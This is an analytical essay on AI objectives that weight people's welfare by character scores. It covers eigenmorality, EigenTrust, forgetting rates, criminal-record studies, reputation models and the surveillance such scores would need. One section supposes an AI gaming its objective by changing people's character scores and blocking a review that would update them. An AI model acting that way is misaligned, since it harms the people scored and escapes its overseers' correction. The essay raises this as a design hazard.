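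In *Morality metrics on iterated prisoner's dilemma players*, Singer-Clark (2014) scored the morality of simple computer programs in a prisoner's dilemma tournament. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player always does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The programs played each other many times, and Singer-Clark calculated their scores from how often each one cooperated with each of the others.

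He and Aaronson used two scales. On "eigenjesus", each a runs from 0 to 1, so cooperating never lowers a player's score. On "eigenmoses", each a runs from −1 to 1, so a player earns credit for refusing to cooperate with bad players. According to Aaronson, a program that always cooperated came first on eigenjesus but below the median on eigenmoses, where the winner was a program that retaliates only after two defections in a row. A program that always defected came last on both.

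Those rankings are sensible enough, but somebody still has to choose between the scales, and Aaronson says the choice is itself a moral judgement. The calculation also ignored who started a fight, so it treated retaliation the same as aggression.

That omission matters a great deal when a majority mistreats a minority. In a case like one of Aaronson's, 98 people cooperate with each other but shun the other two because of how they look. Let a be +1 for cooperating and −1 for refusing, and count everyone as cooperating with themselves. If everyone starts with one credit, each member of the majority has 98 − 2 = 96 credits after the first round. If the other two cooperate with each other and shun the majority back, each of the two has 2 − 98 = −96 credits.

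After rescaling, the majority score 1 and the two score −1, and further rounds don't change these scores. Yet everybody has cooperated with their own group and refused to cooperate with the other. If an AI used these scores as weights, it could increase W by making the two victims suffer.

If the two keep cooperating with the people who shun them, they get 100 credits each in the first round, and their scores settle at about 1.04, compared with 1 for the majority. So they can avoid a terrible score by never retaliating, while the people who mistreat them lose almost nothing. Aaronson raises this problem himself and doesn't claim that his method captures morality. He thinks it could still be useful, just as Google's rankings are useful without definitively settling what is important.

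### Collusion, fake accounts and false accusations

A score that depends on how many people are on each side rewards people for adding to their own. If a community splits 51 to 49 and each side shuns the other, the 51 score 1 and the 49 score −1. If the smaller side then creates three fake accounts that cooperate only with its members, and the larger side shuns them, the smaller side becomes the majority, 52 to 51, and the signs swap. Someone with a bad record can also use a fake account to start again with a clean one.

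A character score depends on people reporting who cooperated with whom, and they can lie. In a community of 100 people who all cooperate with each other and score 1, if ten of them falsely report that one woman refused to cooperate with them, her score falls to about 0.80. The accusers lose nothing, because the calculation cannot detect a lie. Their good reputations make the accusation more damaging.

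File-sharing networks faced similar attacks from users who spread fake files. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, describes a way to give each computer a trust value based on the files it has supplied. As with eigenmorality, ratings from trusted computers count for more. Kamvar and Schlosser's patent, *Method and system for reputation management in peer-to-peer networks*, describes the trust values as the principal eigenvector of a table of normalised ratings. Normalising gives each computer a fixed amount of trust to divide among the others, so it can't gain influence by handing out more ratings.

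EigenTrust defends against collusion by giving some of the trust in each round to a few computers that the network's founders already know to be honest. Suppose that honest users mistakenly pass 1% of their trust to a ring of fake accounts in every round, and the ring passes none back. Without the defence, the ring would eventually hold all the trust. If 10% of all trust goes to those computers in each round, the ring ends up with about 8%, however many accounts it has. False accusations also do less damage, because users can withhold their own trust but cannot cancel what others give.

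The defence has a known weakness. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues report that EigenTrust works very well against three kinds of attack by malicious groups but poorly against one that combines two types of malicious computer. A group of people could try something similar with a character score, with some members behaving impeccably and using their good standing to vouch for the others.

EigenTrust also suits files better than people. A user can open a file to see whether it is fake, but may never find out whether a friend's kindness was sincere. A network can safely avoid a computer that nobody has rated, but an AI shouldn't treat the pain of a newborn or a recluse as if it hardly mattered just because nobody has rated them. The designer of a character score would also have to choose a few people to trust from the start, which means judging their character before the score exists.

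### The AI's incentive to change the scores

The AI may have a reason to manipulate the scores too. Suppose that one person has a welfare of 8 and another has 2. If both have a weight of 1, then

W = 1 × 8 + 1 × 2 = 10

If the AI can get the happier person's weight raised to 1.5 and the other's lowered to 0.5, then

W = 1.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 13

The objective has increased by 30%, although nobody is better off. An AI that maximised W would therefore gain by making happy people look good and unhappy people look bad. The unhappy person would soon end up worse off, because an extra unit of welfare for the happy person would now count three times as much as one for him.

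This resembles Skarsaune's case of the two castaways, except that the AI only needs to change the evidence about people's character, not the character itself. It could look harder for the faults of unhappy people, or give happy people more chances to do good where others can see.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) classifies an AI's manipulation of the measure used to score it as adversarial Goodhart. The models in the study were not capable enough to do this, but the paper warns that later models might be.

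*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) provides a way to analyse such cases. The standard model of an AI's decisions has one fixed reward function, which gives a value to everything that might happen. The paper instead uses several reward functions and lets the AI's actions affect which one applies, because people's preferences change and an AI can influence them. It shows that existing methods of aligning AI with human preferences may systematically reward questionable kinds of influence.

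Character weights create the same problem even if nobody's preferences change. In the example, altering the scores raises W from 10 to 13 under the new weights but leaves it at 10 under the old ones. A designer could therefore have the AI evaluate every plan by the weights people have when it makes the plan, so that it would gain nothing from changing them.

However, the AI might gain by keeping the weights as they are. Suppose that the unhappy man has become kinder and a review tomorrow will raise his weight. After the review, the AI will do more for him and less for the happy person, which is a loss by today's weights. It therefore has a reason to block the review, or to do as much as it can for the happy person beforehand.

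The designer could instead tell the AI to use the scores people would have had if it had never acted. This also removes the reward for changing people's scores. But once an AI had helped run schools and hospitals for ten years, nobody would know what people would have been like without it. The AI would also have no reason to avoid damaging people's characters by accident.

Letting a separate system calculate the scores would stop the AI from editing them directly. The AI could still change them by influencing how people behave, for example by leaving an unhappy man so overworked that he snapped at his colleagues. Requiring the weights to add up to a fixed total would stop the AI from raising W by giving everyone a high character score. It wouldn't prevent the change in the example, where the weights add up to 2 both before and after. Giving everyone a permanent weight of 1 would prevent that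 change, though the AI might still gain by distorting its measurements of people's welfare.

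## Can a score allow for reform and forgiveness?

If a man was cruel at twenty and is kind at fifty, an AI could reasonably derive two different weights from the same record. If the weight depends on his present character, the old cruelty matters only as evidence of what he is like now. If it depends on his whole life, the cruelty counts in its own right, however much he has changed. The formula for a character-sensitive objective leaves this open because it doesn't specify the time or period to which c applies.

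### Present character or a whole life?

Theories of desert, including Arrhenius's, mostly judge people on their whole lives. Many philosophers think that desert rests on what people have done, which nothing they do later can undo. In Feldman's example, the Haves stole everything they own from the Have Nots, who were decent all along. If the Haves all sincerely repented but kept the goods, a weight based on present character would immediately give them the same weight as the Have Nots, which seems unfair. A lifetime weight would also stop people from behaving badly for forty years and then reforming before old age, when they will most need an AI to give weight to their health.

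Derek Parfit argued the other side in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using the example of a Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses at ninety that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. Parfit thought this man might no longer deserve punishment, because so little connects him psychologically with the twenty-year-old. Such connections weaken gradually, so desert could fade gradually too. But the argument applies equally to good deeds, so a woman who risked her life to save strangers at twenty would have lost most of the credit by ninety.

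Writers on forgiveness give a different reason for forgiving past wrongs. Jeffrie Murphy argued that people resent a wrong partly because it expresses contempt for them. A wrongdoer who repents rejects that contempt, so the victim can stop resenting him without accepting the insult. On this view, the passage of time alone is no reason to forgive. A score that reduced the weight of every wrong at the same rate would treat a man who regrets an assault the same as one who has only lacked the chance to commit another.

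Many philosophers also think that only the victim can forgive. An AI is not usually the victim, so the most it can do is stop counting the wrong. It could do this by forgetting the wrong, which changes the score s, or by keeping s and changing w, the function that turns a score into a weight, so that anyone who has made amends gets a weight of 1. The second option would require the AI to recognise real amends, and it would give people a reason to fake them.

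The lifetime view is also hard to apply to young people. Most of a twenty-year-old's life is still to come, so his lifetime weight would be mostly a forecast, and the AI could lower it for wrongs he hasn't committed. Counting only his life so far avoids this but makes mistakes count heavily against the young. If records start at sixteen, one bad year is a quarter of a twenty-year-old's record but only 2% of a sixty-five-year-old's.

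### How fast to forget

A designer who chooses present character needs old acts to matter less than new ones. A simple way to do this is to update the score once a year:

score(t) = λ score(t − 1) + (1 − λ) act(t)

Here act(t) rates how the person behaved in year t, from 0 for cruel to 1 for kind, and λ is the share of last year's score that carries over. Each year multiplies the influence of every older act by λ. If λ is 0.9, a wrong loses half its influence in about 6.6 years and keeps 35% of it (0.9¹⁰) after ten.

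Suppose a man is cruel every year until he turns thirty and kind every year after. With λ at 0.9, his score climbs from 0 to 0.41 after five years, 0.65 after ten and 0.90 after twenty-two. With a lower λ, his score would rise faster, but it would also be noisier because it would draw on less evidence.

The amount of added noise depends on how the formula distributes weight across acts. An act from k years ago has a weight of (1 − λ)λᵏ. The squares of these weights add up to (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), whereas in a plain average of n acts they add up to 1/n. Chance errors therefore cancel as well as they would in a plain average of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) acts. The table shows the reliability that the Spearman-Brown formula gives for this number of acts, assuming a long record, one observation a year, and a correlation of .20 between single observations, as in Hartshorne and May's tests.

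| λ | Years for a wrong to lose half its influence | Influence left after ten years | Equivalent number of observations | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1% | 3 | .43 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 11% | 9 | .69 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 35% | 19 | .83 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 60% | 39 | .91 |

More observations per year would make it possible to forget quickly and still have a reliable score, but only by watching people more closely.

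Quick forgetting also helps people who reform only temporarily. A con man who cheats someone every fourth year and behaves well in between has a true average of 0.75. His score just before each new fraud is 0.93 with λ at 0.5 and a more accurate 0.79 with λ at 0.9.

With this formula, a long memory is no harsher overall than a short one. One bad year lowers later scores by 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on if λ is 0.5, and by 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on if λ is 0.9. Both series add up to 1, so a shorter memory makes the penalty shorter but more severe. A man with five years to live would bear 97% of the penalty if λ is 0.5 and 41% if λ is 0.9.

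The best value of λ for estimating present character depends on how quickly people change. If character drifts at random and each year's behaviour is a noisy sign of it, a score of this form with the correct λ is the best available estimate. With the same correlation of .20, a λ of 0.9 is correct if a typical person's character shifts each year by about a fifth of the standard deviation between people. Bollich and colleagues made their recordings only ten weeks apart, too short a gap to show whether people change that fast.

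### How long an arrest predicts another

Criminologists have longer records, though of arrests rather than character. Blumstein and Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, used the files of more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest in New York State was in 1980. They focused on those arrested at 16, 18 or 20 and followed their records for 27 years. For each year, they calculated the chance of a new arrest among people who had not been arrested again until then. They compared this with the arrest rate of New Yorkers of the same age and looked for when the two became equal.

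| First arrest for | Years until equal, if 16 at first arrest | If 18 | If 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Burglary | 4.9 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

No single λ fits these figures. If λ is 0.9, someone who committed a burglary at 18 still has 67% of the original penalty in his score when his risk matches that of his peers. Someone who committed a robbery at 16 still has 41% at the same point.

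However, the comparison group's rate is easy to match, because the group includes people with recent arrests and the rate counts every arrest, so a man arrested five times in a year counts five times. At the crossing point, the chance of an arrest was still around 10% a year. People who had never been arrested had a much lower risk, below 3% a year even at 16. The risk for people with a record came close to this level but stayed above it, even after twenty years.

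The wait before someone's risk is "close enough" to that of people without a record therefore depends on how much extra risk an employer will accept. For an employer who accepts an annual risk up to 5 percentage points higher and wants to be confident of staying within that limit, Blumstein and Nakamura put the wait at 4.8 years after a property crime at 18 and 8 years after a violent one. That limit is generous, since people without a record have a risk of less than 3%.

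The New York files leave out arrests in other states, which probably shortened these times, while excluding people whose arrests a court had sealed may have lengthened them. The times also come from one state and one year's arrests, and the people arrested lived through the rise in violent crime of the late 1980s.

A falling risk doesn't show that anybody reformed, either. Suppose that half of a group has a 40% chance of arrest every year, the other half has a 4% chance, and neither ever changes. The average risk starts at 22%. After five years, most of the high-risk half have been arrested again. The people who haven't been are mostly from the low-risk half, so their average risk is 7%.

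Employers don't need to know which explanation is right, since the employee is safe either way. The difference matters for a score of character, because if the people were low-risk all along, the original arrest gave a mistaken impression of them. An AI that remembered everything and updated its estimate after every year without a new arrest would correct that impression without any rule for forgetting. But such a year is weak evidence if the person spent it in prison or in hospital.

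Blumstein and Nakamura study only the risk of another offence. They leave open whether a criminal record shows bad character and how that might change with time.

### Clearing the record

Many governments deliberately limit the effect of old convictions. After a set period, Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 treats some convictions as though they had never happened, and many American states seal or expunge old records. Blumstein and Nakamura cite critics who call this institutionalised deception. Another objection is that employers who can't see records may guess at them from an applicant's race, which would hurt people who have never broken the law. An AI that had deleted its records of old offences could similarly guess at them from someone's address or friends.

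Some American states issue certificates of rehabilitation, which leave the offence on file and add evidence that the person has changed. China's rules on "credit repair" let people apply to have some bad entries removed.

The best-known evidence for clearing criminal records comes from Michigan. *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (Prescott and Starr, 2019) followed people who had successfully asked a court to set aside a conviction. Within a year, their wages were more than 22% higher than their earlier wage trend would have predicted, mainly because unemployed people found jobs and people with little work found steadier jobs. They also had very low rates of later crime.

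But only about 6.5% of eligible people obtained an expungement within five years of qualifying. Applicants had to wait, complete the paperwork and persuade a judge. Someone who does all that may be about to look for a better job anyway, and judges may turn down the people most likely to reoffend, so the results may not apply to everyone else who qualified.

After California's Proposition 47 turned some felonies into misdemeanours, officials reduced many old convictions without waiting for a request, in an order close to random. *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2023) found that employment improved among people who had probably requested a reduction, but not among the larger number who received one automatically. Telling people about their reduction made no difference, so the automatic reductions are unlikely to have failed because people didn't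 know about them.

A California reduction still left a conviction on file. In *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (2024), Agan, Garin and colleagues linked court files from four places to federal tax data to study laws that could clear a whole record. These included a federal law that, for jobs paying under $75,000, stops background-check companies from reporting charges that never led to a conviction once they are seven years old, and a Maryland law that does the same for convictions. The companies appear to comply with the federal law, since one large company's data on more than 11 million charges showed no charges without a conviction after seven years. Employment did not detectably rise at the seven-year mark under either law.

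The third was Pennsylvania's Clean Slate Law of 2018. It seals all charges that did not lead to a conviction and, according to NBER's *Does Remediation of Criminal Records Raise Job Prospects?*, some older minor convictions. Agan and colleagues studied people whose records contained only charges without convictions, all at least 18 months old. They compared people whose records the state sealed with people who missed the first round because they owed court fines or fees, and again found no effect on employment. Studies of automatic sealing in New Zealand and of restricted access to old records in Massachusetts had similar results.

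Agan and colleagues suspect that the damage happens early, when someone loses a job because of his record, and that employers still see the resulting gap in his work history long after the record is cleared. Gig work through online platforms was the exception to the finding. More people did it after their records were cleared, though the numbers were small. This fits the explanation, because the platforms check people's records but often not their work histories. The researchers could not see benefits outside the tax data, such as access to housing.

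A low character score could do much more damage early on than a criminal record, because it would affect every decision the AI made about a person. If the AI put less effort into a man's health, housing and education for five years, raising his score afterwards would not undo the harm. He might also have fewer chances to do the good deeds that would raise it.

### What models of cooperation show

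Game theorists have studied forgiveness for a different purpose, to find out what keeps selfish players cooperating. In one common game, a player can give up 1 unit so that another player gains 3. Two players who always help each other each gain 2 units per round.

The tit-for-tat strategy starts by helping and then copies the other player's last move. It works well until somebody makes a mistake. If Alice accidentally fails to help Bob, he refuses to help her in the next round, she refuses him in the round after that, and they take turns retaliating until another mistake breaks the pattern.

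Generous tit-for-tat sometimes helps after a refusal. If each player forgives one refusal in three, a mistake leads to two acts of retaliation on average before both are helping again. But against a player who forgives with probability g, someone who never helps gains 3g per round, while someone who always helps gains 2. Always helping is therefore more profitable than never helping only if g is below two thirds.

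Forgiveness is harder when people judge each other by how they treat third parties, which is called indirect reciprocity. In a model that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1998, each person's image score rises by one point when they help someone and falls by one when they refuse. Players help anyone whose score is high enough. This can sustain cooperation, but someone who rightly refuses to help a cheat also loses a point, so she would protect her score better by helping the cheat. If she refuses, another player may then turn her away and lose a point too.

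Under a standing rule, which goes back to the economist Robert Sugden, people lose their good standing only by refusing to help someone who is in good standing. They keep it if they refuse to help a cheat, and a cheat can regain it by helping others. This corrects the fault in Aaronson's eigenmorality, which treated retaliation the same as aggression. But the rule requires more information, because an observer must know the standing of the person who was refused, which depends on how that person treated others before.

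Researchers later identified eight rules of this general type, known as the "leading eight", that keep cooperation going as long as everyone agrees about who is good. In a 2018 model by Christian Hilbe and colleagues, players instead form private opinions and sometimes misperceive what others do. Most of the eight rules were no longer stable under these conditions, and even where one took hold, cooperation could fall considerably when errors were common.

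Disagreements about who is in good standing spread. If Ann wrongly believes that Ben refused to help someone, she will refuse to help Ben. Everyone else sees her turn away a man in good standing, so they start refusing to help her, and she thinks they are mistreating her for no reason.

An AI that gave each person one score for everybody to use would end such disagreements. If Ben's score were mistakenly low, he would lose his good standing with the whole community instead of only with Ann, and nobody would have a different opinion that might lead to a correction.

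Another approach is to ask why someone refused. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built a simulated player called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which tries to maximise

own payoff + (b₁ × first other player's payoff) + (b₂ × second other player's payoff) + …

where b₁ is its degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the first other player follows this same rule. This is very close in form to a character-sensitive objective, with beliefs about people in place of character scores.

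The player updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and allows for mistakes. For example, suppose Bob initially thinks Alice has a 50% chance of being a Reciprocator, a 25% chance of being selfish and a 25% chance of being an unconditional altruist, and everyone does the opposite of what they intend 10% of the time. If Alice refuses to help him for no apparent reason, his belief that she is a Reciprocator drops to 17%. If she refuses just after he refused to help her, his belief rises to 64%, because a Reciprocator would intend to refuse in return. Helping lowers his payoff by 1 and raises hers by 3, so he will help her next time if his belief is above a third. He therefore helps her after the provoked refusal but not after the unprovoked one.

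In evolutionary simulations, the Bayesian Reciprocator did better than tit-for-tat and similar strategies, and it sustained cooperation in more kinds of games and at more levels of error. It did so by working out what other players believed as well as what they did. But the games were simple, and it already knew which types of player to expect. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that an AI watching real people can't count on knowing which types to expect.

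The weights measure similarity rather than goodness, so a player that the Reciprocator firmly identified as an unconditional altruist would get a weight near zero. This makes strategic sense because an altruist will help anyway, but it would be a terrible way to treat the kindest people in a society. All of these models show which rules keep cooperation going, but those rules don't necessarily treat people as they deserve.

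### People's reluctance to forgive

A score built from people's ratings of each other would depend on how readily raters change their minds. People seem to treat moral reputations as especially lasting. Pagliaro, Ellemers and colleagues (2016), in *Once Dishonest, Always Dishonest?*, asked 299 undergraduates about moral traits such as honesty and about competence traits such as intelligence. The answers below are averages on a scale from 1 to 9.

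| | Morality | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| The judgement stays the same over time | 6.24 | 5.86 |
| The trait shows a person's true nature | 7.18 | 5.29 |
| The trait predicts future behaviour | 7.05 | 5.57 |
| A bad reputation takes effort to repair | 5.64 | 4.32 |

The difference in the first row is small, and the first three rows concern good traits, not failings. The last row is the most relevant to reform, and it shows a large gap. The answers record what students expect, not how long anyone's reputation lasted.

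In *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (2017), Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues report that participants in Italy and the United States thought a fair person more likely to act unfairly than an unfair person to act fairly. The researchers suggest that this expectation protects people, since trusting someone who turns out to be dishonest is usually worse than being too suspicious. They also cite earlier work which found that people need many examples of honesty before they call someone honest, but only a few examples of dishonesty before they stop.

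This kind of caution may make sense when choosing a business partner, but it makes less sense for an AI deciding how much a person's illness matters, because caring about someone's pain doesn't expose anyone to being cheated.

The forgetting formula reduces the influence of old ratings, but it doesn't stop people from giving new ratings for old conduct. A neighbour who remembers a theft from twenty years ago can give the thief a low rating again this year, and the program will record it as new evidence. A designer could ask raters to consider only the past year, but it would be hard to check whether they had.

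## How much of people's lives would have to be monitored?

An AI that raised people's weights when they reformed would have to keep watching them. That is only one of the ways in which a character-sensitive objective leads to monitoring. The full argument goes like this:

- Everyone's welfare is in the sum, so everyone needs a weight, including people whom nobody has ever accused of anything.
- One act reveals little about a person, so the AI needs many acts from different parts of each person's life.
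- People put on good behaviour in public, so their private behaviour is the best evidence.
- The AI has to know that the driver, the patient and the neighbour in its records are the same person.
- People change, so the AI needs recent records.

### How strong is each step?

Even on favourable assumptions, assessing everyone's character would require observing a large number of acts. If 36 observations per person give a reliability of .90, a country of 60 million people would need more than two billion observations.

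Those 36 also have to come from different settings. A man may be patient at work because his manager is there and lose his temper at home. Suppose that 20% of the differences between single acts come from people's general character, 20% from how each person behaves in that particular setting, and 60% from chance. If the AI averages k acts spread equally over m settings, then

share due to general character = 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.20/m + 0.60/k)

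| Settings in which the AI sees 36 acts | Share due to general character |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 6 | 80% |
| 36 | 90% |

If the AI only ever saw people at work, the share could never rise above 50%, however many years it watched.

The same formula shows why the AI would have reason to join records. Suppose that an employer, a school, a hospital and three other organisations each hold records of six acts by the same woman. General character would account for only 40% of the differences between people's scores if each score came from one such file, but 80% if it came from all six. Joining the files requires a shared identifier, like those that China's social credit system uses to link files from separate agencies.

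How often the AI needs new records depends on how quickly it discounts old ones. Under the forgetting formula, if a wrong loses half its influence in a year, the AI needs records of 12 new acts per person each year to keep the equivalent of 36 acts. If a wrong takes 6.6 years to lose half its influence, two new acts a year are enough.

Private behaviour is less reliable evidence of character than it seems, because people who know that the AI scores what they do at home have a reason to put on an act there too. The AI could therefore see how they behave without the act only by watching in secret. Open monitoring might still catch some lapses, since few people can keep up an act all day, but the results would partly reflect people's stamina rather than their character.

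### Could an AI manage with less?

A designer might use only two weights, one for people of above-average character and one for everyone else. This doesn't reduce the data needed by much. If character and errors follow a bell curve, five observations put 77% of people on the correct side of the average, and 36 put 90% there. The mistakes also matter more, because someone just below the line gets the same low weight as someone far below it.

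Lowering the weight of only the worst 1% of people would affect fewer people, but the AI would still have to examine everyone to find them. It could avoid this by counting only serious criminal convictions, which courts already record and which defendants have had a chance to contest. But the weights would then depend on whether a court had convicted people rather than on their character, and an undetected torturer would be treated like anyone else.

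Another option is to let people decide whether to share their records. Suppose character scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. People who share get a weight equal to their score, and everyone else gets the average score of those who don't share. Before anyone shares, that average is 0.5, so everyone above 0.5 shares. The average among the rest then falls to 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 shares too, and this continues until almost everyone has shared.

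Valuing privacy reduces sharing but doesn't stop it. If people would accept a weight 0.1 lower to keep their records private, all but the worst fifth would still share them. A good woman who cares much more about privacy, perhaps because a former partner is stalking her, would stay silent and get about the same weight as the worst people. The designer could prevent this by giving everyone who stays silent a weight of 1, but then nobody would gain by sharing.

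An AI that already read someone's messages and managed their appointments might not need to collect more data, but it would have to use that data for a different purpose. People tell an assistant about their debts, illnesses and quarrels because they want help, and many would tell it less if a confession could reduce the weight given to their welfare. The AI would also know little about people who rarely used it, such as small children. Messages also describe other people, so the AI could score a man who had never used it based on his sister's complaints about him.

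### Unequal observation

Relying on existing records avoids new monitoring, but some people leave far more records than others. Imagine two mothers who each shout at their children once a month. One lives in a hostel where staff write down one outburst in four. The other lives in her own house, and officials hear about one outburst in forty. After ten years, the first mother has 30 outbursts on file and the second has three. Pooling observations makes the AI more confident, wrongly, that the first mother shouts more often.

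Records of good deeds are uneven too. A tax office may have a record of a rich man's donations, but nobody records the hours a poor woman spends looking after her neighbour.

It's usually hard to show that two groups behave alike, because the only records are those that officials made. But *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (*Science*, 2025) used location data from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida, which showed how fast they were driving. Police were 24% to 33% more likely to cite racial and ethnic minority drivers for speeding than white drivers traveling at the same speed. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), minority drivers' fines were also 34% higher, although the researchers found no discernible difference in how the groups drove.

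A character score that counted speeding tickets would therefore rate minority drivers as more reckless than white drivers who drove the same way. The bias in ticketing already affects car insurance prices, which usually rise after a speeding ticket, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago. The institute cautions that the findings may not apply outside Florida or to people who don't drive for Lyft.

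A designer could try to correct the records by dividing each group's tickets by its chance of getting one. But that requires knowing how people really drive, which took more than 19 million location readings in this case. Another remedy is to replace police officers with speed cameras, which treat drivers more equally because they record all of them, though no similar device exists for recording unkindness at home. Both remedies make scores fairer by monitoring more people more closely.

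### What people give up when they are watched

Monitoring may stop some people from being cruel, but it may also discourage legal behaviour, which researchers call a chilling effect. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes Germany's Constitutional Court on someone who doesn't know whether the authorities are permanently storing records of unusual behaviour: "he will try not to attract attention by such behaviour."

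The best-known evidence comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden that revealed mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined whether people then read less about terrorism. He counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism-related keywords on a Department of Homeland Security list, including "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles received 81 million views in total from January 2012 to August 2014.

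Penney fitted one straight line to monthly views before the revelations and another to monthly views after them. A gap between the lines indicates a sudden change, and a difference in slope a change in the trend. Views dropped at once by over 30%, or by just under 25% without the article on Hamas, which attracted huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza. Without that article, the trend also reversed, from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a fall of about 26,000.

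English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its views in the same month, so Penney attributes only about 10 percentage points of the drop to surveillance. He also compared the 30 articles most likely to raise privacy concerns with articles on less sensitive subjects.

| Articles | Immediate drop in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| Terrorism | 26% |
| Domestic security agencies | 19% |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% |
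| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

The drop for domestic security was not statistically significant, but it was not much smaller than the drop for terrorism. When Penney adjusted for the tendency of one month's page views to resemble the previous month's, the gap widened, with drops of 25% for terrorism and 7% for domestic security. The strength of the comparison therefore depends partly on the statistical method.

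The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's own newspaper, praises Penney's care but notes that he counted only views from desktop computers while readers were moving to phones. That gradual move could explain some of the long decline, but hardly a sudden drop in one month. Readers may also have lost interest in terrorism because the news was full of stories about surveillance. Penney's data can't rule this out, because they don't show why people read what they did.

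Experiments can give better evidence of causation. For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks. Each prompt contained a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject, and a randomly chosen 70% of the prompts mentioned the collection of personal data. For example, one article was about new abortion bans in American states, and the version that mentioned data collection was about women deleting period-tracking apps for fear that the data could be used against them.

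After reading about data collection, people felt 0.17 points less comfortable sharing an opinion online, on a five-point scale. Their odds of being willing to search for information on the subject fell by 13%, and their odds of answering a personal question about it fell by 23%. If 60% of people would normally be willing to search, a 13% fall in the odds would lower that to about 57%.

These effects are small, but people felt only slightly more watched after the articles about data collection (an average of 3.77 out of 5) than after the others (3.69), so most of them felt watched either way. The articles also differed in other ways, and a story about women who feared prosecution might make readers cautious even if they never thought about their own data. People who happened to receive more articles about data collection over the six weeks were not consistently less comfortable than people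 who received fewer, so there is little sign of a lasting effect.

Surveys give much larger figures. Festic and colleagues cite one in which 20% to 45% of Swiss users reported holding back from various online activities. But Penney warns that people tend to exaggerate their concern about privacy when researchers ask about it. Daoust Braun et al. (2026) also describe the effects found so far as generally small.

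The risk in Kazakhstan is more serious, because the government there has imprisoned critics and intercepted internet traffic. In *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, Karpa (2026) reminded some of the 5,025 people in an online survey that the government might be able to see their online activity. The reminder made people 3.3 percentage points less likely to answer politically sensitive questions. The reduction was 6.1 points among people who regularly followed foreign media and 0.9 among everyone else. Karpa attributes the difference to better-informed people knowing which opinions are dangerous.

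None of these studies tested anything like a character score. Wikipedia readers had little reason to expect punishment, and the Swiss participants only read about data collection. An AI that used what people read and said to decide how much their welfare counted would give them a much stronger reason to hold back. The effect might be larger, but nobody has measured it.

Self-censorship would also make the scores less informative. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models people who want to defy an authority but fear punishment. In the model, whether people under perfect surveillance defy the authority or hide their wishes depends on how bold they are, not on how much they want to dissent. An AI that saw everything might similarly measure people's boldness instead of their moral character.

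### Can privacy tools solve the problem?

Researchers can learn about a population without learning much about any one person in it. The oldest method is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. In a common version, each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Three answers in four are then true, but anyone who says "yes" can claim that the coin decided their answer.

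Differential privacy turns this idea into a mathematical guarantee. For a single person's answer, it requires that

P(answer, if the fact is true) ≤ e^ε × P(answer, if the fact is false)

for every possible answer, and the same with "true" and "false" exchanged. Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) measures how much the answer can reveal. If ε is 0, the answer reveals nothing.

Suppose ε is 1 and the AI is used to infer whether a man has ever been cruel to an animal. If the odds are even before he answers, his answer can change them to at most e to 1, so the AI can be right at most e/(1 + e) of the time, or about 73%.

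These answers are enough to estimate how common cruelty is in a group. If 10,000 people answer this way and 20% of them have been cruel, about 36% will say "yes". Since the researchers know how often the answers are false, they can work back to the 20%, usually to within about two percentage points. But to set the man's weight, the AI needs information about him in particular. The table gives his expected weight if, as before, a cruel person should have a weight of 0.5 and everyone else 1.

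| ε | Most often the AI can be right | Expected weight after "yes" | Expected weight after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The more the guarantee protects people, the closer together their weights have to be. Assuming even odds that someone is cruel also makes the weights differ more than they usually would. If only 1% of people are cruel, the expected weights at ε = 1 are 0.99 and 1.00.

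Asking more questions doesn't avoid the limit, because each answer weakens the overall privacy guarantee. If the AI asked the man the same question 35 times and he randomised each answer separately at ε = 1, the majority answer would be right more than 99% of the time. Keeping the total ε at 1 across 36 acts would limit each answer to an ε of about 0.03. Each answer would then be true 50.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

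A designer could use differential privacy when studying volunteers to learn which kinds of behaviour tend to go with kindness, without exposing any of them. But applying these findings to a particular person would still require that person's own data.

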